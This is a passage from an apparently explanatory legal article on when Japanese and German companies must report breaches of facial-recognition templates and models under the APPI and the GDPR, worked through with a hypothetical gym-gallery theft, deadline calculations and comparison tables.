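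In July 2026 the PPC proposed accepting a new common form for other cyberattacks, including the simple theft of a gallery. MLex's *Japan PPC seeks comments on draft revisions to data-breach reporting notification* (2026) reports that companies could also report through a platform run by the National Cybersecurity Office. The consultation ran until 14 August. A company should check the PPC's reporting page for the final notice before adding the new form to its breach plan. Until then, the PPC's ordinary online form is the safe choice.

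The Japan Foreign Trade Council (日本貿易会, 2026), a trade association, supported the form but asked for a list or flowchart showing where to send it and when a company can avoid resubmitting the same facts. It also wanted the form to mark which fields a company may leave as "unknown" in its first report. That would help a company that knows its gallery was stolen but does not yet know how the thief got in.

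Since 1 October 2026, a 2025 cybersecurity law has separately required designated infrastructure operators to report certain intrusions into important computers, as Watanabe explains. An airport with face boarding could have to report under both this law and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, but a gym would not.

### When a business may leave out the notice to individuals

At present, a business may replace the notice to individuals with other measures only if notifying them is difficult. The amended Article 26(2) will also allow this if leaving out the notice is unlikely to weaken the protection of people's rights and interests. The business must still report to the PPC.

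Watanabe expects the decision to depend on factors such as the harm the data could cause alone or combined with other information, who received them, whether the business got them back or had them deleted, and whether the people affected need to take precautions. A file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner that confirms deleting it would be low-risk, unlike a leak to an unknown recipient.

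In a 2025 paper on the reform, the PPC gave the example of an internal customer number that means nothing to whoever obtains it. A company would have a weak case for saying the same of an unnamed template, because the right network can match a template to a face, while a customer number has no connection with the person outside the company's records.

Both Houses of the Diet were worried that businesses would judge their own cases too generously. In item 10 of their resolutions, the committees of both Houses used identical words to ask the government to prevent arbitrary decisions, abuse and overly broad interpretation, and to have PPC rules specify which cases qualify and the criteria for judging them.

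For facial data, those rules will need to specify whether readable templates can ever qualify, what proof of deletion is enough, and which alternative measures are acceptable. The simplest solution would be to exclude readable templates unless the business knows who received them and has confirmed that they were deleted. Until the rules are final, a company can prepare by designing a short form for recording its reasons.

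The amended Article 148 will also let the PPC correct mistakes by ordering a business to notify people or make an announcement. The relief will apply only to breaches that occur on or after the day the main part of the amendment takes effect.

### When a model leaks

If an intruder copies the Osaka developer's finished recognition network, the developer can rely on the PPC's view that parameters which no longer correspond to a particular person are not personal information. The APPI's requirement of a searchable database also helps, because nobody can look people up in the network as they could in a gallery, even if someone could extract a training face from it.

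The argument is much weaker for a copy that still has the temporary last layer from training, because the developer may have a list that links each of its rows to one person's photographs. If the rows are individual identification codes, their theft meets the wrongful-purpose trigger. The developer could argue that training adjusts each row gradually and never directly converts one person's face into a row. Neither the Act nor the Enforcement Rules address this point, so reporting is the safer choice.

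Faces can also leak through a model's outputs. The leaked data are the training photographs, which the developer may well hold in a searchable database. If an image generator accidentally shows a user one recognisable training portrait, probably no reporting trigger applies unless the picture comes with sensitive information, such as a diagnosis. If an attacker extracts faces from the model, the developer must report the leak even if it involves only one face, assuming the extraction counts as a leak from the database.

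The government's assurance in the Diet about developers who take the necessary measures concerned violations of the rules on statistical creation, so it does not settle whether those developers must report a leak. A developer who has broken no rule may still have to report one under Article 26.

Under the amendment, the developer's security duties will also cover training data that it has altered so that they are no longer personal information. Watanabe does not list Article 26 among the provisions that apply to such data, which suggests that the developer would not have to report losing them.

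### One theft under both laws

A gym company in Berlin has computed templates for 1,500 members who enter by face recognition. Its subsidiary in Tokyo has done the same for 900 members. Each company decides how to use its own gallery and keeps it on its own server. Each entry contains a name, a membership number and an unencrypted template, but no photographs, payment details or health information.

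On Monday 1 March 2027, at 09:00 in Berlin and 17:00 in Tokyo, the group's security team tells both companies that an intruder has copied the two galleries. The Berlin company serves only people in Germany and the Tokyo company only people in Japan, so each reports under one law. The example assumes that the main part of Japan's amendment is not yet in force.

The Berlin company has 72 hours. Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general rule on time limits, does not count the hour in which the event happens, so the period runs from 10:00 on Monday to 10:00 on Thursday 4 March. The company should aim for 09:00 that day to avoid any dispute over the extra hour.

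The company notifies the Berlin data protection authority, because each German state has its own authority for private companies. It must also tell its members. An unknown thief has their names along with templates they cannot replace, so the company would find it hard to deny that the risk is high.

The Tokyo company must report the breach even though its gallery has fewer than 1,000 members, because the theft meets the wrongful-purpose trigger. If 1 March is day one, the preliminary report is due between Wednesday 3 March and Friday 5 March. Day 60 is Thursday 29 April, a public holiday (Showa Day), so the final report is due on Friday 30 April.

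| Sender | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin company | Berlin data protection authority | Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | What happened, the kinds of data, 1,500 people and records, a contact point, likely consequences and countermeasures |
| Berlin company | Its 1,500 members | Without undue delay | The same in plain language, except the numbers, with advice on precautions |
| Tokyo company | PPC | About Friday 5 March | Whatever it knows of the nine items |
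| Tokyo company | PPC | Friday 30 April | All nine items |
| Tokyo company | Its 900 members | Promptly, in light of the circumstances | Outline, kinds of data, cause, further harm or risk, other relevant information |

The PPC sends some industries' reports to the responsible ministry, so the Tokyo company should check in advance where a gym has to file. Its message to members could read:

> On 1 March 2027 we learned that an intruder had used a stolen administrator password to copy a file from our server. The file contained your name, membership number and face template (numerical data computed from your face). It did not contain photographs, payment details or health information. We know of no misuse so far, but someone could try to use the data to imitate you in another face recognition system. We have switched off face entry, so you will need your membership card to enter. If you log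 in to other services with your face, you may want to add a PIN. If you have questions, you can call us on 03-0000-0000.

The group could send the German members almost the same text, with a contact point in Berlin, and one investigation can supply the facts for both authorities. But the Berlin company must not wait for the Tokyo company's report, which may be due a day later.

The duties would overlap if the Berlin company also hosted the Tokyo gallery. As the Tokyo subsidiary's processor, it would have to tell the subsidiary about the theft without undue delay under the GDPR. The subsidiary would still report to the PPC. The Berlin company would not include the 900 Japanese members in the notification it makes as a controller, because it does not decide how to use their data.

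### Changing the facts

Now suppose nobody attacked either company. A Tokyo employee chose the wrong setting on a storage folder, and a public link exposed the 900 named templates over the weekend. The file contains no special care-required information or means of payment, the employee had no wrongful purpose, and no more than 1,000 people are affected. The Tokyo company therefore has no duty to report to the PPC or to tell its members.

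The company should still check the access log before it closes the case. If the log shows that nobody opened the file, the data does not count as leaked under the PPC's guidance. If an unknown visitor copied the whole file, the company has to consider whether the visitor was attacking it or had merely found the link. If it reasonably suspects an attack, the duty to report applies after all, and the final report is due within 60 days. Even without such a suspicion, the company can report voluntarily, and its members would have good reason to want to know.

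The result also changes if the folder held the templates of 150 former members, because the exposure then affects 1,050 people, above the 1,000-person threshold for reporting. The final report is due on day 30, Tuesday 30 March. If the company had deleted former members' templates on time, those 150 people would not have been affected and it would not have had to report.

Under the GDPR, the number of people affected is only one factor in the risk. If the Berlin company had exposed 900 named templates in the same way, it would have had to notify its authority unless it could show that harm was unlikely, for example because nobody had opened the file.

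Under the Council's October position on the Digital Omnibus, the Berlin company would still have to report the theft because the risk is high. It would have until 10:00 on Friday 5 March, and would report through a national entry point once Germany had one. The proposal will not be law by March 2027, so the company can't use the extra day.

The table applies each law to the same facts. In every row, the company learns of the breach at 09:00 on 1 March. In the accidental cases, it knows that strangers opened the file but does not suspect an attack.

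| Breach | GDPR now: authority | GDPR under the Council's position: authority | APPI now: PPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies named templates | By Thursday 4 March | By Friday 5 March | First report by about 5 March, final by 30 April |
| Link exposes 900 people's named templates | By Thursday 4 March | Contested | No report |
| Link exposes 1,050 people's named templates | By Thursday 4 March | Contested | First report by about 5 March, final by 30 March |
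| Link exposes 1,500 people's names and membership photographs | By Thursday 4 March | Probably no report | First report by about 5 March, final by 30 March |

Today the GDPR requires a report of nearly every leak that must be reported under the APPI, and of many others. The last row shows the reverse, which could happen if the EU limits reports to high-risk breaches. An accidental leak of 1,500 ordinary photographs would then have to be reported to the PPC but probably not to a European authority. The APPI would still not require a report of 900 exposed templates, even though their exposure could do far more harm to the people they identify.
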